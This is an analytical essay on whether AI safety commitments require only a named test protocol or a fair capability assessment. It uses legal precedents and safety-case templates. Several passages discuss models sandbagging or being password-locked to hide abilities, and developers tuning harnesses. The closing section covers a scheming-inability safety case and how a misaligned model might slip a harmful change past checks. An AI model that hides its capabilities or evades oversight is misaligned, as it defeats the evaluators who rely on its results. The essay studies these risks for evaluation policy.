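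People should be able to tell before they act whether they will be complying with a rule, especially if the rule carries penalties, as SB 53 does. A fixed protocol makes this easy, because the developer only has to run the test and compare the score with the cutoff. The principle is familiar in law, but its application to AI evaluations is reconstructed here and has no named defender.

The obvious answer is that a duty to assess a model fairly can depend on what the developer knew, or could reasonably have found out, in March, rather than on hindsight. The developer might then have to test again because of the September harness, without its original decision counting as a breach.

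A defender can reply that "reasonable" effort is predictable only where there is a settled practice. A surgeon can find out what other surgeons do, but a developer that wants to know whether one week of work on a harness is enough has much less to go on, since even METR called its recommendations informed guesses. The reply is fair for methods at the edge of current knowledge, but it doesn't help the developer that scored 38%. Its own records showed 14 refusals and 10 truncated answers, so it had notice of the problem on the day the test finished.

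### Comparability

Developers often judge a new model by comparing it with an older one that they already consider safe. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment and recommends using the same prompting techniques on both models. Otherwise the comparison can easily mislead, as in this invented example:

| | Plain harness | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, already judged safe | 30% | 41% |
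| New model | 28% | 36% |

The new model is less capable than the older one with either harness. But if the developer tested the older model with the plain harness and tests the new one with the improved harness, the new model will score 36% against the older model's 30% and appear more capable. Comparisons between companies can mislead in the same way. A company that elicits its models thoroughly will report more alarming results than a careless competitor with an equally capable model, and may have to apply costly safeguards that the competitor avoids. A fixed procedure removes this disadvantage.

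The Forum reports that developers run and score benchmarks inconsistently and that comparisons are unreliable without careful standardisation, which supports the factual part of this argument. But it doesn't conclude that a standard run is enough. Even for relative assessments, its list of good practices includes checking whether a low score reflects refusals or sandbagging.

Identical procedures can also treat models unequally, because a small fixed token budget tends to hide more of a newer model's ability. A new model that scores slightly below its predecessor under the fixed procedure could score well above it with 50 million tokens. And most capability thresholds aren't comparative. If the threshold is the ability to help a novice make a weapon, ranking models doesn't establish whether any of them has it.

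Comparability is a good reason to name a protocol and keep running it unchanged. It justifies running no other test only if the commitment is itself a comparison, such as a promise not to release the weights of any model that scores higher on suite T than one whose weights are already public. For other commitments, a defender of the named protocol could sensibly propose two tests, a standard one for comparison and a more demanding one for the threshold, much as ARC Prize reports scores under two harnesses. But that proposal gives up the claim that the standard test is all the developer owes.

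### No natural end

A tester can always try another prompt, another tool or a larger budget. In the hacking tests by McFadyen and colleagues, every model was still improving when it ran out of tokens. The Frontier Model Forum says that techniques outside the companies often improve rapidly after a release, so a model that fails a test today may pass it next year with better tools.

The argument built on this evidence has no named defender, but it is easy to reconstruct:

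1. However much elicitation a developer has done, more might raise the score.
2. A duty to find out what the model can do requires all the elicitation that might raise the score.
3. Nobody can do all of it.
4. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.
5. The developer's duty must therefore end somewhere, and the named protocol is the only end that the commitment specifies.

The second step is the weak one, because many duties bind people despite having no natural end. A doctor could always order one more scan, and an auditor could always check one more invoice, but both can be negligent for stopping too early. J&J's duty to make "commercially reasonable efforts" was equally open-ended, and the courts still found that J&J had fallen short of it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests limiting elicitation to the effort that relevant adversaries would realistically make, given their resources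 and alternatives. It would add some buffer for better techniques and possibly an expiry date for the results.

A defender of the argument can point out that the Delaware court had a contractual definition and a comparable product. There is less agreement about what to compare in elicitation, and a developer's estimate of what its adversaries would do is hard to check. The argument holds only if nobody can write a workable stopping rule, a question for the later section on how much elicitation is enough. If such a rule exists, the developer can meet a duty that goes beyond the protocol, and the second step is false.

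The last step still has some force. If a developer has promised to run suite T and has adopted no other limit, a critic who wants more testing should specify how much more, because no one can meet a standard of "more than you did."

### Authority

The same model can fall on either side of a cutoff depending on the token budget, so whoever chooses the budget may in effect decide whether the developer can deploy. If a critic, an auditor or a judge can choose the budget after the developer has published its promise, they can hold the developer to a stricter promise than the one it made.

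Judges and businesses have raised this concern about contracts. The Delaware court warned that the implied covenant does not allow judges to rewrite a contract for a party that now regrets it. According to its page *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in a brief in that case that courts should not imply a term to which a party would not clearly have agreed. The Chamber represents businesses, which naturally prefer narrow obligations, but the court did rule for J&J on that point. No one named here has made the argument about AI evaluations.

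The protocol-only reading still leaves the power to redefine the test with the developer, which chooses the budget when it writes the clause and often again when it runs the test. xAI, for example, changed the version of MASK it used without describing the changes in its model card. If it is dangerous to let an interpreter redefine the test, it is at least as dangerous to let the company whose product is being tested do so.

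The defender's best reply is that a fully specified clause limits both the developer and its critics, because once the developer has published the version, tools, budget and scoring, neither side can adjust them to get the answer it wants. If society wants someone else to set the standard, a legislature can openly give that power to a regulator, as the EU has done by letting its AI Office question the risk scenarios that companies write. This considerably narrows the argument to an objection to unannounced additions by people who, unlike a regulator acting under a statute, have no authority to make them.

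### Riegel v. Medtronic

The best-known legal support for leaving such decisions to a designated authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). In 1994 the FDA gave a Medtronic balloon catheter premarket approval, its most demanding form of review. Two years later a doctor inflated one of the catheters in Charles Riegel's coronary artery to 10 atmospheres, above its rated limit of eight, and it ruptured. The label also advised against using the catheter in arteries like his. Riegel and his wife sued under New York's common law, which is law made through judges' decisions, and alleged among other things that Medtronic had been negligent in designing, testing and labelling the device.

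A 1976 federal statute forbids states to impose safety or effectiveness requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that this clause bars common-law claims challenging the safety or effectiveness of a device sold in the form that received premarket approval. The Congressional Research Service report *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* gives the vote as eight to one and says the barred claims include negligent testing, which is very close to what a critic of a weak AI evaluation would allege.

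Justice Scalia, who wrote for the majority, defended the result partly by arguing that experts at the FDA can weigh the lives a device saves against the harm it does. A jury sees only the injured patient, because the patients who benefited are not in court. Similarly, in AI, a critic who finds one alarming result may have no reason to consider the cost of acting on every such result.

The Court decided, based on the wording of one statute, that a state could not add its own requirements. It did not decide that Medtronic had tested its catheter enough, or that the catheter was safe. Justice Stevens's separate opinion is useful to defenders of the argument from text. He agreed with the dissent about the statute's history and main purpose, but joined the judgment because he thought the statute's words covered Riegel's claims.

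There are good reasons to doubt that the decision carries over to a protocol that a developer wrote for itself, chiefly that the FDA, not Medtronic, had judged the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval and granted it only on finding a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. In an earlier case, the Court had declined to treat 510(k) clearance, the route in J&J's contract, as a federal requirement of this kind, because the FDA's review there focused on equivalence, not safety. The 510(k) route was also far more common, with 3,148 devices authorised that way in 2005 and 32 given premarket approval. A protocol that a developer writes, runs and scores itself has had less outside scrutiny than any of those 3,148 devices.

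After premarket approval, the manufacturer must still tell the FDA about new studies that it knows of or reasonably should know of, and the FDA must withdraw approval if it determines that the device is unsafe under the conditions on its label. States can also let patients claim damages when a manufacturer breaks the federal rules. A developer that models its position on Medtronic's would therefore have to report the September harness to someone with the power to take its model off the market.

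Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought Congress had not intended to remove most patients' right to sue. She quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who had written that even the most thorough regulation may fail to identify a product's problems. The majority didn't need to deny this, because it based its decision on the statute, not on a claim that approval catches every problem.

A later case fits a self-written protocol better. In *Northwest, Inc. v. Ginsberg* (2014), an airline ended a passenger's frequent flyer membership, supposedly because he had abused the programme by complaining too often, and he sued. Federal law prevents states from regulating airline prices and services. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished obligations the parties adopted voluntarily, which a court may enforce, from obligations a state imposes. Minnesota law governed the agreement and doesn't let parties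 opt out of the implied duty of good faith, so the Court treated that duty as imposed by the state. The passenger therefore could not use it to add to what the airline had agreed to do.

Both sides can use this distinction. A developer's published protocol is an obligation it adopted voluntarily, so *Northwest* is no excuse for breaking it. If a court demanded extra testing in the name of good faith, that duty would look more like one the state had added. But the Court drew the distinction to apply an airline deregulation law, and where no such law exists, a state is free to add duties. The Court also said that the meaning of good faith varies among states. Some use it to protect what the parties expected, while others use it to enforce community standards of fairness.

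The Court reassured passengers that they could leave an airline with a bad reputation and join a competitor's programme. People at risk from a badly tested AI model have no equivalent option, since they may never have been its customers.

### Incentives

Suppose a company's lawyers are choosing between a promise to deploy a model only if it scores below 50% on suite T and a vaguer promise to deploy it only if the company judges the risk acceptable. If critics treat the named test as a minimum, the first promise requires both a passing score and a sound judgement of the model's capabilities, while the second requires only the judgement. A cautious lawyer will choose the second, and the public will lose the test result, which was the only part of the promise it could check.

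This argument is a reconstruction, and it applies mainly to the version of the fair-assessment reading that treats the protocol as a minimum. If the protocol is only one piece of evidence, the developer can explain away a bad score and risks much less by naming a test.

Recent changes to developer frameworks are consistent with the argument but don't establish it. Anthropic dropped its 1% rule and its sixfold buffer, and xAI dropped its limit on MASK. Neither company blamed critics for reading its promises too broadly. Anthropic said its methods went out of date too quickly. xAI dropped its limit after critics applied it literally to Grok Code Fast 1, which suggests that a strict reading can also lead companies to drop precise promises, though xAI hasn't said that this was the reason.

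Williams and Freund discuss Karnofsky's related point that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. The new policy comes with a roadmap of goals that the company calls "no hard commitments". Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow in practice. In their account, the cost of the safeguards and the fear of falling behind competitors drove the change, and interpretations of the testing clauses played no part. Still, any reading that makes a promise harder to keep gives a company some reason to weaken it.

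The protocol-only reading also gives developers an incentive to name an easy test, since the named test is all they owe. A defender can reply that an easy test is at least visible. Anyone can read "one attempt per task, without tools" and complain, whereas nobody can prove that a company failed to make a "significant effort". This is a real advantage, but it depends on readers who understand the details. Few people would see anything wrong with a limit of 1 million tokens, although AISI's results suggest that it would hide much of what current models can do.

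Lawmakers can reduce both problems by specifying what a safety commitment must contain. If a law requires every developer to publish its token budgets, harnesses and number of attempts, a company gains less from being vague and finds it harder to hide a weak test.

### The clauses it fits

The argument is strongest when the clause fixes everything that affects the score: the model version, tools, number of attempts, token budget and scoring. Such a clause leaves no discretion for the developer to abuse and no missing terms for its critics to supply. The rest of the document must also not contain a general promise of effort, since J&J's experience shows that a court may enforce such a promise even after refusing to imply one.

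The case is also stronger if someone other than the developer agreed to the protocol. An acceptance test negotiated in a contract between a government institute and a company would qualify, as would a harmonised standard under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, for the obligations that the standard covers. In both cases the other side had a chance to ask for more, which the readers of a voluntary framework never had. The protocol should also have an expiry date, so that the parties can add better elicitation methods when they renew it and nobody has to interpret the old text as requiring them.

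The argument is weaker for a clause like xAI's limit on MASK, which named a benchmark and a number but left the mode and the instructions open. The developer must meet the number, but the argument doesn't justify choosing whichever settings produce the lowest rate. The argument hardly applies to OpenAI's promise to approximate what an adversary could get out of a model, or to Anthropic's recommendation of a "strong argument", because neither clause names a test that a developer could run to satisfy it.

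## The case that a fair assessment requires more

On the fair-assessment reading, the developer that scored 38% on suite T still has testing to do, because the model could have scored 54%. The argument for this view starts from the capability threshold and treats the test as a way of finding out whether the model has reached it:

1. Purpose: a threshold concerns what a model can do, and a test score is only evidence of that.
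2. Knowledge: a developer who knows that its protocol understates a model can't honestly report that the model is below the threshold.
3. Ageing: a protocol written for last year's models and tools measures less of what a model can do each year.
4. The adversary: people who misuse a model don't have to keep to the protocol's budget or harness.
5. Conflict of interest: the developer usually writes, runs and scores the test, and it gains from a low score.
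6. Running the named protocol therefore doesn't, by itself, complete the assessment.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about purpose. Without it, the other premises would show only that the named test is a poor one, which a defender of the protocol-only reading can admit.

### Purpose

An honest score is a lower bound on what a model can do, but claiming that a model is below a threshold requires an upper bound. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, drew this distinction in a call for proposals in early 2025. It wanted evaluations to aim for "reliable upper bounds on AI agent performance within available budgets", and worried that current methods weren't mature enough for the role that if-then commitments give them. It also asked for benchmarks with construct validity, meaning that low scores, as well as high ones, should correspond to real-world performance. A score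 that counts 14 refusals as inability doesn't meet that standard. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already warned that many evaluation suites were limited as indicators of capability or safety.

The obvious objection is that someone can follow a rule without serving its purpose. A 30 mph speed limit exists to prevent accidents, but a driver who does 29 in thick fog has obeyed it. Drafters choose a number so that nobody has to argue about the rule's purpose when applying it, and an evaluation suite with a 50% cutoff does the same.

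The driver in the fog may still be guilty of careless driving, because the law contains a general duty as well as the limit. Whether a developer has a similar duty depends on the document. Many frameworks describe the dangerous ability in words and promise safeguards once a model has it, so the developer has a general duty that the test is meant to serve. The clause about suite T, read alone, contains only the number. A supporter of the fair-assessment reading has to find the capability threshold elsewhere, perhaps in the framework's introduction or in what the company told the public. Those sources give the reading weaker support, which may not be enough if the clause also fixes every setting.

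### Knowledge

A developer with a weak score can comply with SB 53's rule on misleading statements by claiming less. But claiming less doesn't satisfy a commitment to deploy a model only if it is below the threshold, since a caveat in the report doesn't change whether the model is below it.

A lawsuit about children's nightclothes shows how a court may treat a company that knows its test is bad. In December 1969, four-year-old Lee Ann Gryc reached across an electric stove to switch off a timer, and her flannelette pyjamas caught fire. The fabric had passed the federal flammability test, in which a laboratory held a flame for one second to a small, dried strip of cloth mounted at 45 degrees. A napped fabric like flannelette passed if it didn't catch fire or took more than four seconds to burn along five inches. This one took 9.8 seconds on average. Newspaper also passed, with a 48% margin.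 But when an expert dressed a mannequin in a copy of the pyjamas and touched the hem to a similar stove burner, the front burned from hem to neck in four or five seconds.

The manufacturer, Riegel Textile, argued that it was entitled to rely on the test. In *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of Minnesota disagreed and upheld $1 million in punitive damages on top of $750,000 in compensation. The court accepted that passing the test might be relevant, but held that it didn't rule out punitive damages. Riegel's head of research had known that newspaper passed the test, and had told a senior official. Another senior official had written in 1956 that the company was sitting on "somewhat of a powder keg". A federal court later cited *Gryc* in *Oldenburg v. Gymboree Corporation*, where the defendants argued that a child's dress had passed the same test.

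AI developers can test a protocol on a model they already know to be capable, such as a password-locked one, which hides its ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the protocol gives that model a low score, a low score for a new model isn't reassuring.

A duty that depends on what a developer knows is easier on one that never reads its transcripts. A developer that finds the 14 refusals has to act on them, but one that files the score without reading the transcripts can say it knew nothing, and could even sign the declaration that METR wants from testers. The premise therefore has to cover what a developer would have learned with ordinary care. That makes it less precise but still workable, since reading a sample of failed runs is about the least one could ask of a tester.

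### Ageing

The federal flammability test was also old. Only Congress could change it, and no new standard appeared for fourteen years. In 1967 Congress gave the Secretary of Commerce the power to update the standards so that they could keep pace with new technology. In *Laurette R. Raymond v. Riegel Textile Corporation* (1973), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that the standards were still unchanged at the time of its case. A twelve-year-old's flannelette nightgown had burst into flames within two seconds of touching a hot grill, and the court upheld her award of damages.

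Elicitation methods change quickly, and AISI's hacking results suggest that a developer who runs the same protocol every six months may learn less each time. An ageing protocol is a reason for a fresh assessment, but that assessment may not produce a higher score, because leaked questions can inflate results on an old test.

A defender of the protocol-only reading can answer, using the foreseeability point from J&J's case, that drafters who fixed a token limit with no expiry date accepted the consequences, and that an outdated clause needs amending.

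This answer works for a protocol that two independent parties negotiated, because either can refuse to renew it on the old terms. It works badly for a developer's own framework, because the developer decides when to amend it, knows best how outdated the protocol is, and may benefit from leaving it alone. Still, if the commitment contains only a fully specified test, the test's ageing can't create a duty to test more, though it does give the developer a reason to tell the framework's readers that the test is out of date. A developer couldn't have looked up in early 2025 which advances in tools, prompting or training should trigger a new evaluation, since Open Philanthropy listed that as an open question.

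### The adversary

Misusers can spend the same money as a tester and get a very different result. Suppose a protocol gives a model one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks, at $10 a run, and the model has a 2% chance on every task. The tester spends $1,000 and typically records a score of about 2%. A criminal who cares about only one of those targets can spend the $1,000 on 100 attempts at it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

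1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 ≈ 87%

The tester's 2% is an accurate average, but the criminal has no reason to use the model the way the tester did. The criminal can also wait for a better harness, which the tester can't do without delaying the release.

Misusers also have disadvantages. Most are worse at elicitation than the developer's engineers. They don't have a helpful-only version of the model, and on a hosted service they have to get past filters and monitoring a hundred times without losing their accounts. A developer could reasonably object that its modest protocol already elicits more than any realistic attacker would. If so, this premise gives the developer no reason to test further.

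That objection holds when the threat is an unskilled person using a monitored product, but not when someone can steal or download the weights. Even for a hosted model, the developer has to consider the most successful of many attackers, who can share what they find. The premise also has little relevance to thresholds that don't involve misuse by outsiders. If the danger is a model that automates AI research, the developer's own engineers are the people most likely to bring out that ability, and a fair test would give the model a harness about as good as the one they use at work.

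### Conflict of interest

A developer that tests its own model usually wants to release it. Gallagher objects that the party that gains most from a release also defines what is safe enough and judges whether the model meets that standard. She cites Steven Adler's remark that companies shouldn't grade their own homework. The commentators Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient.

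A developer's conflict of interest can weaken a test result without anyone lying. Suppose one in five models that reach testing is over the threshold. A disinterested tester wrongly clears 10% of those, while a developer that stops testing once the score is comfortably low wrongly clears 30%. Both clear 95% of the models under the threshold. After a clean result from the disinterested tester, the chance that the model is over the threshold is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.76), or about 2.6%. After a clean result from the developer, it is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.76), or about 7.3%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a reader may reasonably ask an interested tester for more evidence.

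Developers can reply that a motive isn't proof of bad work, and that they understand their models better than anyone. Some also have internal checks. A speaker in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* describes the stress-testing team as a "second line of defense" that reviews all of the company's capability reports for flaws. A good internal reviewer would probably catch the refusals and truncated answers in the suite T example. But the reviewers work for the company that wants to release the model, and outsiders can't see how often it overrules them.

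A sharper reply is that a conflict of interest calls for a different tester rather than a longer test, since an independent body could run suite T exactly as written and still get 38%. This is correct, but it doesn't address who wrote the test. Gallagher argues that auditing adds little when the audited company has also written the standard. She would like AI to have something similar to American financial reporting, where a nonprofit board writes the accounting rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. She also reports the opposing view of Dean Ball, a policy writer, who thinks the best standards should come from technologists because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define them. The flammability test illustrates the danger of leaving standards to the industry alone. According to the Supreme Court of Minnesota, the textile industry originally devised the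 test, and there was evidence that it protected the industry more than the public.

### The T.J. Hooper and the Restatement rule

American courts had dealt with self-set standards long before that. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter. A gale rose the next day, and each tug eventually lost a barge off New Jersey. Four other tows had stopped at the Breakwater, partly because of the morning's radio forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The masters of the *Montrose* and *Hooper* heard neither forecast because their own radio receivers weren't working. The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor supervised the receivers.

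The Southern District of New York's *The T.J. Hooper* (1931) records the owner's argument that no statute or other duty required a tug to carry a receiver. On appeal, the Second Circuit held the tugs liable anyway in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Judge Learned Hand acknowledged that only one line supplied its tugs with receivers. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that a whole trade may be slow to adopt new devices, and "It never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages." By "tests" he meant standards of care. A statute did cover radio transmitters for calling for help, but not receivers for hearing forecasts.

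The case weakens the argument from notice, because there was no settled practice about radio receivers in 1928 either. But Hand relied on an adequate set being cheap and reasonably reliable. That reasoning applies well to a developer that already has a helpful-only version of its model and leaves it out of the test, but less well to one that skips months of specialised training that might not raise the score.

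Section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, similarly provides that compliance with a statute or regulation doesn't prevent a finding of negligence "where a reasonable man would take additional precautions". The First Circuit quoted this section in the nightgown case. Courts disagree about how much compliance should count. The First Circuit cited a 1966 Oregon decision that treated an FDA-approved drug as reasonably safe as a matter of law. In product defect cases, according to Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance*, the traditional position is that compliance is useful evidence but doesn't decide the case. Pennsylvania's highest court departed from that position in late 2023 by declaring such evidence inadmissible.

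A principle from Geistfeld (2023) would limit the Restatement rule by making the effect of compliance depend on whether the regulation rests on a policy decision relevant to the injured person's claim. If regulators have already weighed the same risk against the cost of reducing it, a court has good reason to respect their choice. The transmitter statute involved no such decision about forecasts. Applied to AI, the principle would favour a developer that follows a European standard whose drafters had considered how much elicitation to require, but it would give little help to a developer that picked its own token limit.

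However, *The T.J. Hooper* and the Restatement concern tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, rather than the interpretation of promises. Tort law imposes a duty of care on a tug owner regardless of what the owner has promised. A voluntary commitment may require only the named test, as J&J's contract suggests, even if a developer that keeps it could still lose a negligence case when its model injures someone. The two tort authorities establish that passing a test isn't proof of care, but the commitment itself requires more only if the developer promised a careful assessment. Support for that reading has to come from the earlier argument about purpose.

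### Volkswagen

One possible comparison for an AI model that passes a weak evaluation is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which passed the prescribed emissions test and then polluted heavily on the road. In Europe a manufacturer can't sell a car without type-approval, which includes a test of its exhaust gases. A High Court judgment published by the UK Judiciary (2020) sets out the allegation that the engine's software controlled nitrogen oxides (NOx) during the test and stopped doing so in normal driving. Research in the United States led to the disclosure that the cars consistently emitted far more NOx on the road than in the test. Volkswagen admitted in the US that the software was a "defeat device" under American law. AFP's *EU court finds against 'Dieselgate' car firms* (2020) reports that the company had installed it in 11 million vehicles. Bloomberg (2020) put the cost to the company at more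 than €30 billion.

The EU's top court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled on such software in case C-693/18 on December 17, 2020. Its press release, *Arrêt dans l'affaire C-693/18* (2020), names the manufacturer only as "Company X", but AFP reports that this is understood to be VW. The court held that a manufacturer may not install a device that systematically improves emission control during approval tests in order to obtain approval. Sidley's *European Court of Justice ruling on defeat devices in diesel vehicles* (2021) explains that the device is unlawful even if the same improvement occasionally occurs in normal use. EU law has an exception for devices that protect the engine, but the court ruled that preventing ageing or clogging didn't qualify. Since September 2017, the EU has also required new types of car to pass a road test in which portable equipment measures their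 emissions in traffic.

The comparison with a weak AI evaluation has an important flaw, because VW's software was a deliberate deception that made the car behave differently in the test. A developer that allows only one attempt and no tools has not altered its model. VW also broke a written rule, the EU ban on defeat devices, so the court didn't need to decide whether an honest manufacturer that passed the test owed anything more. The AI equivalent would be a developer that trained its model to recognise suite T and fail it, which is unacceptable even under the protocol-only reading.

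The tests also measure different things. An emissions limit concerns how a car behaves in ordinary use, which researchers can check by driving it. A capability threshold concerns the most a model could do for someone trying to misuse it, and researchers have no safe way to observe that directly.

In a later ruling that is closer to the AI case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) held that software that fully reduced NOx only within a "temperature window" of 15 to 33°C was also a defeat device. Such software works properly in conditions like those of the laboratory and less well in much of ordinary European weather, so it doesn't have to recognise a test. An AI developer could likewise leave its model untouched and choose test conditions that happen to give the result it wants.

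Honest developers can learn more from the on-road test. Even if nobody cheats, a laboratory test can be a poor predictor of how a car performs in traffic, so the EU added a more realistic test while keeping the standard one. It did this by changing the rules, as a defender of the protocol-only reading would recommend.

### An honest developer with an outdated protocol

Suppose a developer wrote a protocol for testing hacking ability in mid-2025, with a limit of 2 million tokens per task and a cutoff score of 20%. The limit suited the models of the time. In autumn 2026, the developer runs the same protocol on a new model like AISI's hypothetical one, which scores 5% at that limit but would reach 30% with 50 million tokens. The developer sees only the 5% and sincerely believes that the model is far below the threshold.

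The argument here rests on the premises about purpose and ageing. The model has an ability that the developer promised to guard against, and the safeguards are off because the test is out of date. The premise about knowledge doesn't apply, at least in its narrow form, because the developer's report is mistaken but honest. The conflict of interest doesn't explain the error either, since a disinterested tester using the same protocol would also have got 5%.

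Whether the developer is at fault depends on what it could have found out. AISI's evidence on token budgets had been public since March 2026. If every doubling adds the same amount, one more run at 4 million tokens would have raised the score from 5% to about 10%, and the developer could hardly have mistaken that for a plateau. The tug masters hadn't heard the forecast either, and the court judged them by what they would have heard on a working radio. If the developer had tested in mid-2025, before anyone had reason to expect scores to keep rising with the budget, it would have done nothing wrong at the time, but it would have had to test again once it learned of the new results.

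Honest belief still matters for blame. The punitive damages in *Gryc* rested on what Riegel Textile knew, while the child in the nightgown case won compensation because the fabric was unreasonably dangerous, regardless of what the company believed. A critic could similarly call the hacking assessment inadequate without accusing the developer of bad faith.

### A developer that tunes its setup

Now suppose the clause names suite T and the 50% cutoff but doesn't specify the harness. A developer tries six harnesses on the full suite and gets 44%, 47%, 49%, 52%, 55% and 57%. It reports the 49% and deploys the model. The 49% came from a real run, and the developer hasn't altered the model.

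This developer can't claim ignorance, because it has the other five scores. It might say that the scores differ only by chance, which is possible with 100 tasks. But if the harnesses are equally good, the best estimate is the average of all six runs, which is just under 51%. If they aren't equally good, the model can do better than 49% with the right one. Neither explanation supports reporting that the model is below the cutoff. The 57% isn't a fair figure either, since it is the highest of six scores.

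A defender of the protocol-only reading will also want to condemn a developer who tries six harnesses and reports the third-lowest score, and can say that the developer didn't run the protocol faithfully. But the clause doesn't forbid either step. The defender can call them unfaithful only by appealing to the test's purpose, and so has to accept part of the argument from purpose. If the test's purpose determines which harness a developer may choose, it is hard to explain why it should have no bearing on the refusals and the length limit.

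Outsiders would struggle to detect the tuning. A score just below a cutoff is weak evidence of it, since scores from untuned tests sometimes fall there too. Grok 4.1 met xAI's limit on dishonesty by one point, and Gallagher, who is highly critical of the company, doesn't allege that xAI tuned the test. Open Philanthropy asked researchers to find out how easily a developer could train a model to do worse on a dangerous-capability test without anyone noticing. Choosing among harnesses is easier than such training and leaves no trace in the model, so an auditor would need a record of every run, including the ones the developer discarded.

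## What a safety case requires beyond a passed test

A safety case has to support the conclusion that the system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Running suite T fulfills a promise to run suite T, but it isn't enough to support that conclusion. If the test poorly measured what the model can do, the safety case fails, even if the developer followed the protocol exactly.

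The two readings matter less for a safety case, because they disagree only about what a developer promised to do. The wording of a commitment still determines whether a company has to make a safety case, and one that promised only a score below 50% hasn't promised that. But Anthropic now recommends arguments in place of fixed tests, and OpenAI introduced safety cases for its own models in autumn 2026.

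### An inability argument, step by step

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) present a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable hacking risk. The argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards (an inability argument). A developer could instead argue that its safeguards would prevent the harm (a control argument), or that the model could cause harm but consistently behaves well (a trustworthiness argument). Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood, and because developers at the time largely relied on it, often implicitly.

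The template breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until test results or other evidence can support each of them directly. Some steps replace a claim about the real world with a claim about something similar that testers can measure. Each replacement needs a side-claim that the two are similar enough. If suite T consists of hacking tasks, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Harm: the developer lists the ways the model could add to cyber risk, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One might be a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer looks for the easiest attacks, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
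2. Tasks: suite T stands in for the attack. Its tasks might be capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Experts or baseline experiments must support the claim that skill at these exercises indicates skill at real attacks.
3. Elicitation: the testers got at least as much out of the model as the attacker could.
4. Results: with the model's help, the non-expert still performed worse on the tasks than an attacker one tier up, such as a cybersecurity apprentice.
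5. Real use: the tasks and test conditions resemble real attacks closely enough that the model won't raise a non-expert to that tier in reality either.

Nobody can list the tasks involved in a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet, so tests can't cover it. For novel attacks, the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and evidence that the developer would respond effectively. They add that a model with public weights may need a more far-sighted argument, because the developer can't take it offline.

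### What following the protocol establishes

If a developer followed its protocol, it didn't invent the score or take it from the wrong version of the model. That supports the claim about results, but it doesn't directly support the claims about tasks, elicitation or real use.

Goemans and colleagues require the developer to explain separately why the evaluation is sufficient evidence that the model can't do the proxy tasks, including evidence that the testers followed best practice. If the protocol reflects best practice, following it gives some support to the claim about elicitation, but only to the extent that best practice is reliable. The developer must also argue that a model with the dangerous ability would probably have scored above the cutoff under this protocol. The developer that scored 38% can't make that argument, because its records contain refusals and truncated answers on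 tasks the model could solve.

A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the protocol is thorough, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability, and 95% of models without it score below the cutoff under either protocol. If only 10% of models with the ability score below the cutoff under a thorough protocol, a low score raises the chance that the model lacks the ability from 50% to about 90%. If 70% of them score below the cutoff under a weak protocol, a low score raises that chance only to about 58%.

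The other steps can fail too. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the five steps, and the steps are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A perfect audit of the test records could raise confidence in the results to 100%, but the chance that the whole argument holds would rise only to about 66%. The model might still be safe if a step failed, so these figures describe the argument and not the risk. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk thresholds because they think AI risk can't yet be calculated rigorously enough to use them.

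### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend). It argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. Proxy evaluations suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this kind of argument indirect, because it shows that a model lacks a skill the harm is assumed to require. A direct argument would rest on tests of the harmful action itself.

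Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining a Google DeepMind safety case. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises the company for publishing its argument and tests. The reviewers considered the relevant question to be how strongly test results support a claim, rather than whether the model passed or failed. Two of them tried to assess that strength formally and found the exercise useful for thinking about the evidence, though the outputs weren't directly useful.

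Some of the review's most serious objections have nothing to do with elicitation. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 a bad code deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. Both were accidents that required no stealth, whereas Google DeepMind's safety case concerned a model acting on its own goals. But if ordinary checks can miss one disastrous change made by mistake, a model might not need exceptional stealth to get a deliberate one through. The argument would then be unsound even if stealth were elicited perfectly, because a model could cause the harm without the ability being tested.

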